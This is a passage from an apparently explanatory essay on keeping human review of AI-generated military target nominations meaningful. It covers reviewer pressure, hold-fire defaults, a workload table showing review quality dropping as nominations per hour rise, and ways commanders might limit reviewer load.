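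A reviewer who sees a mistake must also be able to stop the attack without suffering for it. The operators in QinetiQ's simulations rejected proposals when they were unsure, but their colleagues were not under fire. Aboard the Gettysburg, people who could have prevented the shootdown did not speak up firmly enough. Before the Minab strike, the pressure came from commanders in a hurry to find targets.

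Design can remove some of this pressure. The system can hold fire when the reviewer does not answer, as at PACT level 3, and can let the reviewer answer "not sure", which sends a drone for another look. Commanders can avoid judging reviewers by the number of targets they approve. Said's proposal for Kabul goes further by making it one person's job to raise objections. That role could also become a formality, especially if the objections never change anything.

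Rejecting a proposal can also lead to deaths, because a launcher that escapes may still fire. A reviewer who rejects everything protects every lorry driver but makes the system useless, so testers need to measure a as well as b. Inserting false proposals, as in the test for safety clearance, measures only b.

**Enough time and few enough cases.** These two conditions are one, because the time for each case is the time available divided by the number of cases. If a proper check takes two minutes, one reviewer can check 30 nominations an hour. Suppose that under pressure the reviewer checks those 30 properly, with 90 per cent accuracy, and approves 95 per cent of the rest without really looking. The next table assumes, as before, that half of the nominations are lorries.

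| Nominations per hour | Share properly checked | Share of approved targets that are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 90% |
| 60 | 50% | 64% |
| 100 | 30% | 57% |
| 300 | 10% | 52% |

Most of the benefit of human review disappears when the workload doubles. At 300 nominations an hour, the reviewer works without a break and every strike still has human approval, but the result is almost the same as with no reviewer.

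Targeting staff seem to be taking on larger workloads. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 were presumably moving information rather than judging targets, and software can safely take over that work. But some of them could also have noticed that a targeted building had become a school.

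Before the Minab strike, hundreds of new locations were reportedly added to the lists of potential targets within weeks (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*). More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Critics told a hearing in Washington in September that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

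A commander who cannot find more reviewers can keep human approval a real check by limiting how many nominations each reviewer receives. The software could send the most urgent nominations first and hold the rest until a reviewer is free. This works better for buildings than for launchers, which may drive away before anyone reviews them. The commander could also raise the confidence score required before the software nominates a truck as a launcher. Reviewers would then see fewer ordinary trucks, but the software would also fail to nominate some real launchers.
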